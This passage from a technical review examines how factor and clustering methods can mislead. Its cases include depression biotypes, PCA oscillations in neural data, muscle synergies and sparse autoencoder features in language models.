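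1. They kept only the connectivity features that correlated with at least one symptom.
2. They ran canonical correlation analysis on these features and the symptoms, and used the first two pairs of weighted sums.
3. They placed each patient on a plane according to the two connectivity scores.
4. They grouped patients who were close together on this plane and settled on four clusters, partly because that number gave the best ratio of variation between clusters to variation within them.

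The first component linked connectivity with loss of pleasure and slowed movement (correlation about 0.95), and the second linked it with anxiety and insomnia (about 0.97).

The first step imposes hard sparsity on the patterns by giving more than 99% of the features a weight of zero. The canonical correlation analysis itself had no sparsity penalty, so it could give weight to every remaining feature. The published threshold for keeping a feature was P < 0.005, which about 166 of the 33,154 features would pass by chance for any one symptom. The corresponding author later explained that the team had kept about 80% as many features as there were patients, or roughly 176.

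The biotypes appeared medically useful. Among 124 patients treated with magnetic stimulation of the brain, 82.5% of those in biotype 1 improved, compared with 25% in biotype 2 and about 30% in biotype 4. Drysdale and colleagues also trained a program to tell patients from healthy people, which correctly classified 86% of 477 new people. They checked the program's accuracy by shuffling the diagnoses, but did not run a similar test on the canonical correlations or on whether the clusters existed.

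### The same procedure in 187 other patients

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues followed the original procedure with 187 Dutch patients who had depression, an anxiety disorder or both (*Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, 2019). From 37,675 connectivity features, they kept the 150 that correlated most strongly with any of 17 symptoms. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, so the replication succeeded by the original standard.

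They then tested the correlations on patients the analysis had not used. They divided the patients into ten groups, selected features and fitted the model on nine, and measured the correlations in the tenth. They repeated this with each group as the test group, and the correlations averaged 0.07 and −0.07.

Next, they shuffled the symptom records 1,999 times so that each brain scan was paired with another patient's symptoms, and repeated the selection and the canonical correlation analysis each time. About 64% of the shuffled datasets gave a first canonical correlation at least as high as the real one (p = 0.64). They also calculated Wilks's lambda, a statistic that summarizes all the canonical correlations. The standard formula for its significance, which ignores the selection step, gave p < 0.0001, while shuffling gave p = 0.99.

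The components were also unstable. Dinga and colleagues repeated the analysis 187 times, leaving out a different patient each time. Removing a single patient greatly changed the loadings, which are the correlations between a component and the original variables, and patients moved between clusters. Drysdale and colleagues had tested the stability of their clusters, but they resampled the patients only after selecting the features and fitting the components, so their test could not detect instability in those steps.

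Finally, Dinga and colleagues tested whether the data contained any clusters at all. The index that had indicated four clusters in the original study indicated three in the Dutch data. As M3C does for tumors, they compared this result with simulated data that had no clusters, using sets of 187 points drawn at random from a single Gaussian cloud of the same shape. The index was at least as high in 45% of the simulated sets as in the real data (p = 0.45).

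### Why the selection step must be part of every test

If connectivity had nothing to do with symptoms in 187 patients, the correlation between one feature and one symptom would still differ from zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. With 37,675 features and 17 symptoms, there are about 640,000 correlations to choose from. If the symptoms were also independent of one another, each of the 150 most strongly correlated features would have a correlation of about 0.27 or more with at least one symptom.

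If the analyst shuffles the symptoms but keeps the same 150 features, a typical feature's strongest correlation with any symptom falls to about 0.15, so the real data look exceptional even though there is no true association. If the analyst selects 150 new features after every shuffle, a typical feature's strongest correlation is also about 0.27, and the real data look ordinary.

Cross-validation can go wrong for the same reason. If the analyst selects features using all 187 patients, the chance correlations will also appear in the 19 or so set aside for testing, because those patients helped produce them. If the analyst selects features using only the other 168, the chance correlations will average zero in the test group.

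Even without selection, using so many features for so few patients inflates the correlations. With 187 patients, the best-fitting weighted sum of 150 random features will explain on average 150/186, or 81%, of the variation in any one symptom. That is a correlation of about 0.90, and canonical correlation analysis can raise it further by also choosing the best mixture of symptoms. Random numbers in tables of this size would be expected to give a first canonical correlation of about 0.99. The standard formula for Wilks's lambda is also unreliable when there are nearly as many variables as patients. Repeating the whole procedure on shuffled data deals with all these problems, because the shuffled data have the same dimensions and go through the same steps.

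### The case for the original result

The Dutch patients differed from the original ones in ways that could have hidden a real relationship. All the patients in the original analysis were in a depressive episode that had resisted treatment. In the Dutch group, 30% were not depressed when they were scanned, and another 34% had only mild symptoms. The Dutch patients also rated their own symptoms and came from four scanning sites instead of two, and the Dutch study used a different method to correct the scans for head movement. Dinga and colleagues got similar results when they left out the patients who had only an anxiety disorder, but they acknowledged that their study was not a direct replication.

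The near-zero correlations in the Dutch patients are therefore weak evidence about people with severe, treatment-resistant depression. But the finding that the procedure can return correlations of 0.99 from unrelated data does not depend on who the patients were. Dinga and colleagues recommended caution and wrote that the evidence was insufficient to "conclude (or disprove)" that distinct biotypes exist.

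Drysdale and colleagues also assigned 92 patients left out of the cluster analysis to biotypes, using only their connectivity. Each biotype had a symptom profile similar to the one found in the original patients. Dinga and colleagues agreed that this would not happen if connectivity and symptoms were unrelated. But the same result could occur without four separate groups. If patients vary continuously, dividing the range at the same points in a new sample will again give groups with different average symptoms.

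The same objection applies to two other results. When 50 patients had a second scan several weeks later, 90% fell into the same biotype as before, but this could mean that each person's connectivity changes slowly. The biotypes' different responses to magnetic stimulation could also reflect a gradual change across the plane, in which case assigning patients to biotypes makes predictions worse. Dinga and colleagues point out that a tiny change in connectivity could move a patient close to a border from an 80% predicted chance of improvement to 20%. All the patients in the comparison received stimulation, so it can't separate response to the treatment from a general tendency to recover.

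Members of the original team responded to an early version of the criticism. In *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression*, Grosenick, Shi and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed data from the same 220 patients and acknowledged that the first study had not extensively tested whether the canonical correlations were stable. They randomly split the patients 1,000 times, using 90% for training and 10% for testing, and selected the features again in each training group.

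| | Features kept | Median correlation in test patients |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20 | 0.557 |
| No penalty | 190 | About 0.1 |
| Ridge penalty | 160 | 0.735 |

Without a penalty, the correlation in the test patients was highest with 20 features and then declined. The original analysis had used about 176 features, close to the number at which the correlation had almost disappeared. The ridge penalty shrinks the weights without setting any to zero, so the improvement it produced did not come from making the patterns sparser.

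The figure of 0.735 is probably too high, because Grosenick and colleagues chose the number of features and the strength of the penalty from more than a thousand combinations by comparing results in the same test patients. They noted that a proper measure of prediction would need a further group of patients whose data had not been used in these choices. Even so, the reanalysis is better evidence of a real relationship than the original correlations were, because each model's symptom predictions were tested in patients whose data had not been used to select its features.

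The evidence for particular brain connections is weaker. When the team kept 20 features, only three appeared in more than 80% of the splits. With 160 features, 25 did. Many features carry similar information, so a model can predict symptoms about equally well with different ones. An analyst who named a component after the features selected in one split could therefore name it differently after another split.

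Grosenick and colleagues also tried to explain why the Dutch results were different. They analyzed 184 patients with a mixture of depression and anxiety disorders and processed the scans using the Dutch team's method. More features than expected by chance correlated with 10 of 16 symptoms, compared with 14 of 16 in the original patients, and the effects were smaller. This supports the view that the choice of patients or the processing matters, but Grosenick and colleagues changed both at once, so their analysis can't separate the two effects. They also objected that Dinga and colleagues had not corrected for differences between scanners, although the published Dutch analysis did adjust for the scanning site.

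The reply did not test whether four clusters fit the data better than a single continuous distribution. Grosenick and colleagues wrote that four was not the only possible number of clusters, and suggested that researchers examine whether rating patients on several continuous scales would work better than sorting them into subtypes.

### How many patients does a stable result need?

In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) simulated pairs of tables with a known association to find how many people a study needs for a 90% chance of detecting the association and for errors below 10% in its strength, weights, scores and loadings. For a true correlation of 0.3, a study needed about 50 people per feature, counting the features in both tables, whereas studies of brain and behavior typically have about five.

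The Dutch analysis had 187 patients and 167 selected features and symptoms, or 1.1 patients per variable. The original study had about the same ratio. At 50 patients per variable, the Dutch analysis would have needed 8,350 patients, without allowing for the initial search through 37,675 features. A stronger true association would need fewer patients.

Helmer and colleagues also collected 100 canonical correlation analyses from 31 publications. The number of people per feature alone predicted most of the variation in the published correlations (R² = 0.83). Studies with fewer people per feature reported stronger associations, as expected if overfitting had produced much of their strength. *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders*, a 2024 review, found that most studies had fitted and tested their models on the same people, and that most had fewer than ten people per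 feature.

Two large collections of scans show how sample size matters. Helmer and colleagues reduced the brain data and the behavioral data to 100 components each. In 948 people from the Human Connectome Project, a permutation test found a significant association, but the weights varied greatly between separate groups of participants. In 20,000 people from the UK Biobank, the weights were almost identical, and the correlation was about 0.5 both in the people used to fit the model and in others. A study can therefore have good evidence that brain and behavior are related but too little to identify the features responsible.

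Small samples also affect cross-validation, but they tend to lower the correlation in held-out participants below the true one, because poorly estimated weights predict badly in new people. The near-zero correlations in the Dutch study therefore do not rule out a moderate association. They show that the fitted components were not useful for predicting symptoms in other patients from the same study.

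Stable weights can also be wrong. Helmer and colleagues ran the same simulations with partial least squares, a related method that maximizes covariance instead of correlation. In small samples, its weights could be similar from one sample to the next and still be far from the truth. They tended to follow the direction in which the brain or behavioral data varied most, whether or not that direction was related to the association. Helmer and colleagues also tried sparse canonical correlation analysis, and its advantage appeared to depend on the shape of the true weights.

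### Later attempts to find subtypes

Other researchers have found different numbers of subtypes. *Identification of depression subtypes and relevant brain regions using a data-driven approach* (Tokuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2018) found three in scans, questionnaires and biological measurements from 67 patients and 67 healthy people. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, describes a study by Mingrui Xia and coauthors that found two in scans of 1,148 patients. These studies used different methods and data, so their results don't strictly contradict one another, but they don't confirm the original four subtypes. Miranda, Paul and colleagues (2021) reviewed 20 studies of several disorders in *Systematic Review of Functional MRI Applications for Psychiatric Disease Subtyping* and found inconsistent results for every disorder. They advised researchers to test whether the data contain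 any clusters before deciding how many there are.

*Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* (Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did include such a test. It used 41 measures of six brain circuits that earlier research had linked to depression and anxiety, rather than searching through thousands of features. The measures came from scans of 801 patients at rest and during tasks. The paper reported six biotypes, which differed in symptoms, performance on cognitive tests and response to treatment.

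Following Dinga and colleagues, they compared their clusters with clusters in data simulated from a single Gaussian distribution. They used the silhouette index, which is near 1 when patients are much closer to their own cluster than to the next and near 0 when they are about equally close to both clusters. The six biotypes scored only 0.065, but this was significantly higher than in the simulated data (p = 0.016). In the Dutch study, three clusters had scored 0.34, which was not significant (p = 0.19). The raw values are not comparable because one team clustered patients on 41 measures and the other on two, so each value has to be compared with its own simulated data.

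The test gives some evidence that the 801 patients do not follow a single Gaussian distribution. It doesn't establish that there are six groups, since every solution from five clusters to the maximum of 15 passed. Tozzi and colleagues chose six partly because one of the groups showed the reduced brain activity they had predicted during a task requiring self-control. Another of the six had no prominent circuit abnormality.

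The low silhouette score and the stability tests both suggest that the groups overlap heavily. Tozzi and colleagues measured agreement between clusterings on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Agreement stayed above 0.75 when they left out one patient at a time but fell to 0.35 when they left out a random 20% of the patients, so the biotype assigned to many patients depended on who else was in the sample.

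## What do factor methods report in neural recordings when the answer is known or absent?

Nobody knows how many subtypes of depression exist, so researchers can only check proposed subtypes indirectly. Neuroscientists who record from many cells at once face the same difficulty, because they rarely know what the cells are computing. Some have therefore tested their methods on a system they already understand, or on data that lack the structure they are looking for.

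### A microprocessor that runs video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers and, in almost identical form, in the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analyzed the transistors as if they were neurons.

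Computer science students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes the numbers in its registers (small internal stores) or communicates with the outside world. One unit does the arithmetic, using adders built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A successful analysis would recover at least part of this description.

Jonas and Kording applied NMF with six components to the first 100,000 time steps of each game. For Space Invaders, they compared each component's activity with 25 signals of known purpose. Two components correctly followed the chip's two-phase clock, one for each phase. A third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

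These components are real and correctly named, but they explain very little. The clock sets the pace of every operation, so it looks much the same whatever the chip is calculating. The read-write signal shows when the chip stores a number, but not which number or how the chip arrived at it. An analyst with only the six components couldn't work out that the chip contains registers and an adder.

Jonas and Kording suggest several reasons. The simulation covered only the start of each game, so many of the chip's functions were never needed. NMF also adds up contributions, while transistors combine signals in other ways. For example, an AND gate turns on only when both inputs are on, which no weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce. NMF also cannot represent a hierarchy in which gates form adders and adders form an arithmetic unit.

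Jonas and Kording gave NMF favorable conditions. They chose six components by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they displayed the clearest matches among 150 possible pairs of components and signals. They also started NMF from a point calculated from the data instead of a random one, so they could not have tested the components' stability by rerunning the program, which would have returned essentially the same ones.

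Experiments on the chip could mislead too. When Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, they found that 1,560 were necessary for all three games and 186 were necessary for only one. The transistors carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing from microprocessors to brains. Neurons are analog and far more complicated than transistors, they typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs, and they evolved rather than being designed. But Jonas and Kording point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyze. It has only one type of transistor, it is deterministic, and the researchers could record all of it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on brains.

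That last claim goes further than the evidence. A single chip cannot show how often these methods fail on brains, and some may work better where many neurons carry similar signals. But neuroscientists often infer that a variable matters to the brain's computation because a component follows it, and the study provides a clear counterexample. In the chip, a component did follow a variable, but that did not explain the computation.

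### Oscillations from signals that do not oscillate

In 2023 Shinn showed that PCA, which is not a sparse method, can find oscillations in data that contain none. Two very common properties of data are enough to cause this: signals that change smoothly, and signals with the same shape that occur at different times.

A small example shows how shifts in time can do this. Suppose nine neurons fire in sequence during a recording of eight time steps. Each neuron is active once, for two steps in a row, and starts one step after the neuron before it. The first and last neurons are active for only one step of the recording because their other active step falls outside it. No neuron fires rhythmically. Adjacent time steps have similar activity, and the similarity between any two steps depends only on how far apart they are.

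If we subtract the average activity at each time step and run PCA, the first component is exactly one cycle of a sine wave and accounts for 28% of the variance. The second accounts for another 25% and is roughly the same wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The two components trace a loop when plotted against each other, which looks like a rhythm even though every neuron fired only once. PCA produced waves in maps of gene frequencies for much the same reason.

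*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's work, explains that very different datasets can yield similar components because they share the same slow fluctuations. Checking the components on new data doesn't help because the new data will be smooth too, and Shinn found that ordinary cross-validation fails to detect these phantom oscillations. A better check is to look for the rhythm in the original signals, or to run PCA on artificial data that are equally smooth but have no rhythm.

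More flexible methods have related problems. Neuroscientists use a technique called jPCA to look for rotations in the combined activity of many neurons. It first reduces the activity to a few components, x, and then fits the equation

rate of change of x = M × x

where M must be skew-symmetric, meaning that each entry above the diagonal is the negative of its mirror image below. An equation of this kind can only describe rotation. The method therefore returns the best-fitting rotations for any dataset, and the analyst has to judge whether they fit well enough to mean something. Dyer and Kording cite work showing that jPCA can find rotations that do not exist.

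### Surrogate recordings for populations of neurons

In 2017 Elsayed and Cunningham developed null data for testing whether a claimed pattern in neural recordings goes beyond features researchers already know about. A typical experiment produces a three-way table of neurons, times and conditions, such as the direction in which a monkey reaches. The known features are that each neuron's activity changes smoothly over time, some neurons tend to be active together, and similar conditions produce similar responses.

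Simple shuffling is too easy a test, as it was for the ovarian cancer subtypes, because it also removes the smoothness. Elsayed and Cunningham instead generated artificial recordings (surrogates) that keep the averages and correlations across time, neurons and conditions but are otherwise as random as possible. The analyst looks for the claimed structure in both the real recording and many surrogates. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains that the real data should give a stronger result if they contain coordination beyond these simpler features. AI researchers use a comparable control when they train sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights.

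Elsayed and Cunningham tested two published findings. The first was that weighted sums of neurons' activity in the prefrontal cortex could separate information about a vibration from information about the animal's decision, in monkeys that had to remember and compare vibrations. The surrogates showed this structure about as strongly as the real recordings, so it was expected from the simpler features alone. The second finding was that activity in the motor cortex rotates when monkeys reach. These rotations were significantly stronger in the real recordings than in the surrogates.

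In the prefrontal result, the separation is not evidence of any organization in the population beyond the basic similarities across conditions that the surrogates keep. Those neurons could still carry information about vibrations or decisions, because such information could be part of those similarities.

The test also depends on how many signals the researchers recorded. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) used 1,000 surrogates for each dataset and found significant rotations in neural activity. To compare neurons fairly with muscle or movement signals, the researchers repeatedly drew random groups of only as many neurons as they had of those signals, and the rotations were no longer significant. A nonsignificant result for a handful of muscles could therefore reflect the small number of recordings.

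Passing the test doesn't show what causes a pattern, either. The 2021 study trained artificial neural networks to control a simulated arm using feedback from the limb, and rotations appeared even in networks without internal recurrent connections, which many neuroscientists had assumed generate the rotations in the motor cortex. The rotations in monkeys may be more than a by-product of smoothness and still come partly from signals that the arm sends back to the brain.

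### seqNMF, a method with the checks built in

In some brain areas, neurons fire one after another in a repeated order. Ordinary NMF handles such sequences badly because each pattern describes a single moment, so a sequence needs a separate factor for every step. Convolutional NMF uses patterns that extend over time:

activity of neuron n at time t ≈ sum over factors k and delays ℓ of W(n, k, ℓ) × H(k, t − ℓ)

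Here W(n, k, ℓ) is how strongly neuron n fires ℓ steps after sequence k begins, and H records when each sequence begins and how strong it is.

If the analyst asks for more factors than there are sequences, this method returns redundant factors. Two factors may jointly describe every occurrence of a sequence, one may describe its first half and the other its second half, or two copies of the same factor may each describe different occurrences. All three solutions fit well, and the program can return a different one from each random start.

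Mackevicius, Bahle and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised discovery of temporal sequences in high-dimensional datasets, with applications to neuroscience*, introduced a toolbox called seqNMF to deal with this. Its main tool is an added penalty:

λ × sum over times t and pairs of different factors i and j of (match between pattern i and the data at t) × (activity of factor j near t)

If factors i and j are copies of the same sequence, pattern i matches the data every time the sequence occurs, including the occurrences the program has assigned to j. This makes the penalty large, and the program can reduce it by removing one copy and using the other for every occurrence. Because the penalty covers activity near time t as well as at t, it also discourages splitting a sequence into halves.

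Mackevicius and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated recordings with three sequences of ten neurons each, which occurred about 60 times. They set the program to find 20 factors. With the penalty, it put the three sequences into three factors and gave nearly the same answer on every run. Without the penalty, the fit was about as good, but the factors varied from run to run.

They also tested whether each factor was statistically significant in data not used for fitting. The test measures how much a sequence stands out in the new data compared with altered versions in which the neurons fire at scrambled delays. With the penalty, the number of significant factors closely matched the true number of sequences. Without it, all 20 factors were significant. A duplicate or half of a real sequence will also recur in new data, so the test can rule out a sequence that only fits noise but can't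 show that the program has divided the real ones correctly.

If the penalty strength λ is too small, the redundant factors return, and if it is too large, only one factor remains however many sequences there are. Mackevicius and colleagues look for the λ at which improvement in the penalty balances loss of fit, and recommend trying two to five times that value. This range worked well in simulations where neurons sometimes failed to fire, fired at random or fired at the wrong time, or where sequences ran at different speeds. Ordinary sparsity penalties on both the patterns and the activities did about as well, but required choosing two settings correctly instead of one.

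Some ambiguities remain even with the right settings. Suppose one group of neurons sometimes fires alone and sometimes together with a second group. An analyst can describe the data accurately with one factor for each group or with one for each kind of event. The seqNMF method has separate penalties that favor one description or the other, but the recording alone doesn't show which is closer to the underlying process.

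Another check tests whether the data contain sequences at all. The program shuffles the time steps, keeping all the neurons' activity at each step together. The method can still describe neurons that fire simultaneously, but it fits neurons that fire one after another less well because the shuffle destroys their order. The toolbox turns the difference in fit between the original and shuffled data into a "sequenciness" score between 0 and 1. In simulations, the score rose roughly in proportion to the share of sequences among the events. The shuffle also removes any smoothness over time, so this test is easier to pass than a comparison with surrogate data that stay smooth.

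In recordings from the rat hippocampus, seqNMF found sequences that matched those researchers had previously identified by aligning the recordings with the animals' behavior, which provides an independent check. Such alignment is very difficult in young songbirds raised without a tutor, because their songs vary so much. The evidence for sequences in these birds therefore relies more heavily on the method's own tests. Mackevicius and colleagues found repeated sequences in the birds, and *Self-organization of songbird neural sequences during social isolation* (2023) later used both the sequenciness score and visual inspection to support the same conclusion.

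### Do muscle synergies come from the nervous system?

Movement scientists apply NMF to electrical recordings of muscle activity, arranged in a matrix with a row for each muscle and a column for each moment. A few patterns, called muscle synergies, usually account for most of the activity. One study of human reaching described 19 muscles with five synergies, and a study of balance in cats described 15 muscles with four. Many researchers concluded that the nervous system simplifies movement by controlling muscles in groups.

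Kutch and Valero-Cuevas (2012), in *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies*, argued that the limb itself could produce such results. A limb has more muscles than joints, and for small movements

changes in muscle length = R × changes in joint angles

where R lists the leverage of each muscle at each joint. If only two joints move, two numbers determine the length changes of every muscle. Now suppose that each muscle independently resists being stretched and does nothing when it shortens. The muscles' activity will follow a few shared patterns although nothing controls them as a group.

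To test this, they attached motors to the seven tendons that move the index finger in cadaver hands. They moved each finger by hand, measured how far the tendons shifted, and calculated how active each muscle would have been if it had resisted stretching independently of the others. They made the same calculation for a computer model of the leg.

They also studied the forces a finger produces when held still. They switched its seven tendons on and off in all 128 combinations and measured the force at the fingertip. From these measurements, they calculated every pattern of muscle activity that could produce a given force in each of 16 directions. They then used PCA to count the components needed to describe these patterns, and repeated the analysis with a simpler leg model.

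| | Muscles | Components needed for about 80% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Finger moved by the experimenter | 7 | 2 |
| Leg model with the foot moved | 44 | 5 |
| Finger producing force | 7 | 2 |
| Leg model producing force | 14 | 7 |

Two components for seven finger muscles is a ratio of 0.29, close to the ratio of about 0.26 in the reaching and balance studies. In the leg model, components from one posture could reconstruct the activity of every muscle in many other postures because the leg's mechanics had not changed much. Some researchers had taken this kind of result as evidence of a neural origin. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas suggest that mechanics could also explain why stroke patients have similar synergies in their affected and unaffected arms.

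The result for leg forces is much weaker evidence against the neural explanation. The model needed seven components for 14 muscles, so these constraints would not explain an experiment that found only two or three. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas also used only PCA and did not check whether NMF would return the specific synergies others had published. They showed that a small number of components is weak evidence of neural control, but did not claim to have disproved neural control.

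They proposed two controls. The first is to have people produce forces of every possible strength and direction, so that the task no longer limits the combinations of muscles, but this might take too long or tire the participants. The second, more practical control is to build a mechanical model of the limb for each experiment and test whether the recorded activity has fewer components than the model predicts.

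Defenders of the neural explanation replied with experiments that stimulate the nervous system directly, which avoids the constraints of a task. *Muscle Synergies in Parkinson's Disease*, a 2020 review, describes studies in which stimulating the spinal cords of frogs, rats and cats activated muscles in fixed groups. In frogs, researchers also cut the nervous system at different levels and found circuits for synergies in the brainstem. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas had already questioned the use of stimulation because it is unclear whether it can produce every combination of muscles an animal can use.

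Stimulation may also be too crude to show how the brain normally works. In *Muscle synergies evoked by microstimulation are preferentially encoded during behavior*, Overduin, d'Avella and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that the long, strong pulses used in such studies raise doubts, so they compared stimulation of a monkey's motor cortex with natural grasping. More often than expected by chance, the synergy that stimulation evoked most strongly at a site was also the one that nearby neurons followed most closely during voluntary movement. This is better evidence than stimulation alone, because the neurons were active without artificial pulses.

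*A spinal origin for the obligate flexor synergy in the non-human primate* (2025) examined the tendency of some stroke patients to bend the elbow whenever they lift the arm. The researchers stimulated the motor cortex, brainstem and spinal cord in monkeys and recorded whether the shoulder muscles, elbow muscles or both responded. Because a strong pulse can spread to neighboring cells and make muscles appear linked, they also analyzed the weakest pulses that produced any response. They concluded that this synergy originates in the spinal cord.

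*Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives* (2023) reports that synergies changed when people with complete spinal cord injuries received electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. The participants did not regain sensation, so the researchers attribute the changes to the nervous system rather than the task. This shows that neural signals can alter synergies, but not that the nervous system controls muscles only in groups.

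*Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation* (2013) describes another experiment, in which Berger and colleagues tested a prediction about learning. They had people control a virtual object with their muscle activity, then changed the effect each muscle had on it. People adapted more slowly when the change was incompatible with their existing synergies than when they could still use them. This difference would be less expected if people could recombine individual muscles freely.

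In their reply, *The neural origin of muscle synergies* (2013), Bizzi and Cheung call the mechanical argument an important contribution but cite evidence from child development. Newborns have a few basic patterns of leg muscle activity, and new patterns appear as children learn to walk. This fits the idea that the nervous system acquires synergies, but it doesn't rule out a mechanical explanation, because a toddler's body and movements also differ from a newborn's.

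*Muscle synergies in neuroscience and robotics*, another review from 2013, found no consensus on whether synergies reflect the organization of the nervous system or the design of the experiments. The stimulation and learning experiments make it likely that the nervous system activates some muscles in groups. They provide much less support for any particular synergy that NMF extracts from a new recording, unless researchers have also stimulated the relevant neurons or ruled out limb mechanics as the explanation.

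## Do sparse autoencoders trained on language models fail in the same ways?

Unlike scientists who study muscles or brains, AI researchers can read every number a language model computes, change any of them and rerun the model as often as they like. But nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so a feature found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs checking as much as a muscle synergy does. Researchers have run many of the same checks on SAEs and found examples of all four kinds of misleading factor.

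### What an SAE optimizes and what the researcher sets

For each token (a word or word fragment), the SAE receives the list of numbers x that the language model computes at one layer. It then calculates

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z holds the activities, the columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and the b's are constant offsets. The function f replaces negative values with zero. In its original form, training minimizes

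‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the activities z)

The researcher chooses the SAE's width, or number of features, which corresponds to the rank in a factor model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for a layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, where each token has only 2,304 numbers.

The researcher also chooses how sparse the activities should be. The usual measure is L0, the average number of features active on a token. The penalty λ controls L0 only indirectly. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) explain in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that it also shrinks the activities below their true size and can leave some features permanently inactive. Many newer SAEs therefore control L0 directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activities for each token and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK applies the same limit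 on average across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. The original penalty grows with the size of the activities, while TopK limits only their number. Much of the instability described below depends on this difference.

### Different features from the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The SAEs shared 42% of their features by this standard. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Meta's much larger Llama 3 8B, shared only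 30%.

Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of features found in a single SAE. With nine SAEs trained on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Agreement fell as the SAEs became wider or had more active features per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than the others. Earlier studies had found that runs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features, but those studies used narrower SAEs with this penalty.

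In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured the stability of each feature separately by counting how often it had a close match in the other SAEs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In the main setting, about half the features were stable and about a tenth were unstable. Training on 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it leveled off.

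The unstable features seemed to matter little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones were active less often. Removing the unstable features still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

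Although these features changed direction from run to run, together they covered much the same part of the space, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and SAEs recovered them almost every time. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and a typical learned feature in that plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. The SAEs found roughly the right plane but divided it differently from run to run, much as a table Q can mix the factors of a matrix without changing the fit.

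### Why the 50 most important features were the least stable

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) seems to contradict the claim that unstable features matter little. Delisle and Tan measured each feature's importance by how much worse the language model predicted text when they set that feature's activity to zero. In five models, only 5–11% of the 50 most important features had a match in another run, compared with 47–63% of all features.

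Delisle and Tan traced the problem to a few extremely large numbers, known as massive activations, that many language models produce at certain tokens. In the middle layers they studied, these activations made a single direction, the first principal component, account for 70–99.9% of the variance. An SAE must reproduce this direction accurately or its error will be enormous, but it can do so in many ways.

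Call the dominant direction v, and let u be any direction at right angles to it. An SAE could use one feature that points along v. It could also use two features,

d₁ = 0.28v + 0.96u and d₂ = 0.28v − 0.96u

which both have length 1. If both have an activity of 1.79, the u parts cancel and the sum is v. Another run could choose a different direction in place of u. Its two features would also reproduce v exactly, but their cosines with d₁ and d₂ would be only 0.08 in size, so none of them would count as a match.

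The same cancellation makes each feature look important. If we remove d₁, nothing cancels the u part of d₂, and the squared error rises to 3.19. Removing both would produce an error of only 1. Delisle and Tan found evidence of this effect in real models. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, they removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction. The average damage was 88–100% of that from removing the whole feature.

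Massive activations also inflate the usual measure of reconstruction. The SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Hypermutated tumors caused a similar problem in cancer genomics.

### Whether the two results conflict

The results seem to conflict mostly because the teams examined different features. The features that together reproduce the dominant direction make up about 1% of those in use, so a random group of unstable features, like the ones Gerasimov and colleagues removed, may contain few of them. Ranking features by importance puts them at the top. Across all features, Delisle and Tan also found that more important features were slightly more reproducible, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19.

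The two teams also prepared their data differently. Gerasimov and colleagues normalized the activations before training, which may have weakened the dominant direction. Their SAEs explained about 89% of the variance in GPT-2, whereas Delisle and Tan's explained 99.6% with fewer features and the same number active. This suggests that the dominant direction accounted for much less of the variance in Gerasimov and colleagues' data.

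The overlap between runs also depends on how researchers measure a feature's importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's positive activations with other positive values it often takes, instead of with zero, runs on GPT-2 shared 83% of their top 50 features. Runs on Pythia-1.4B still shared only 27.5%, so the use of zero explains some of the instability but not all.

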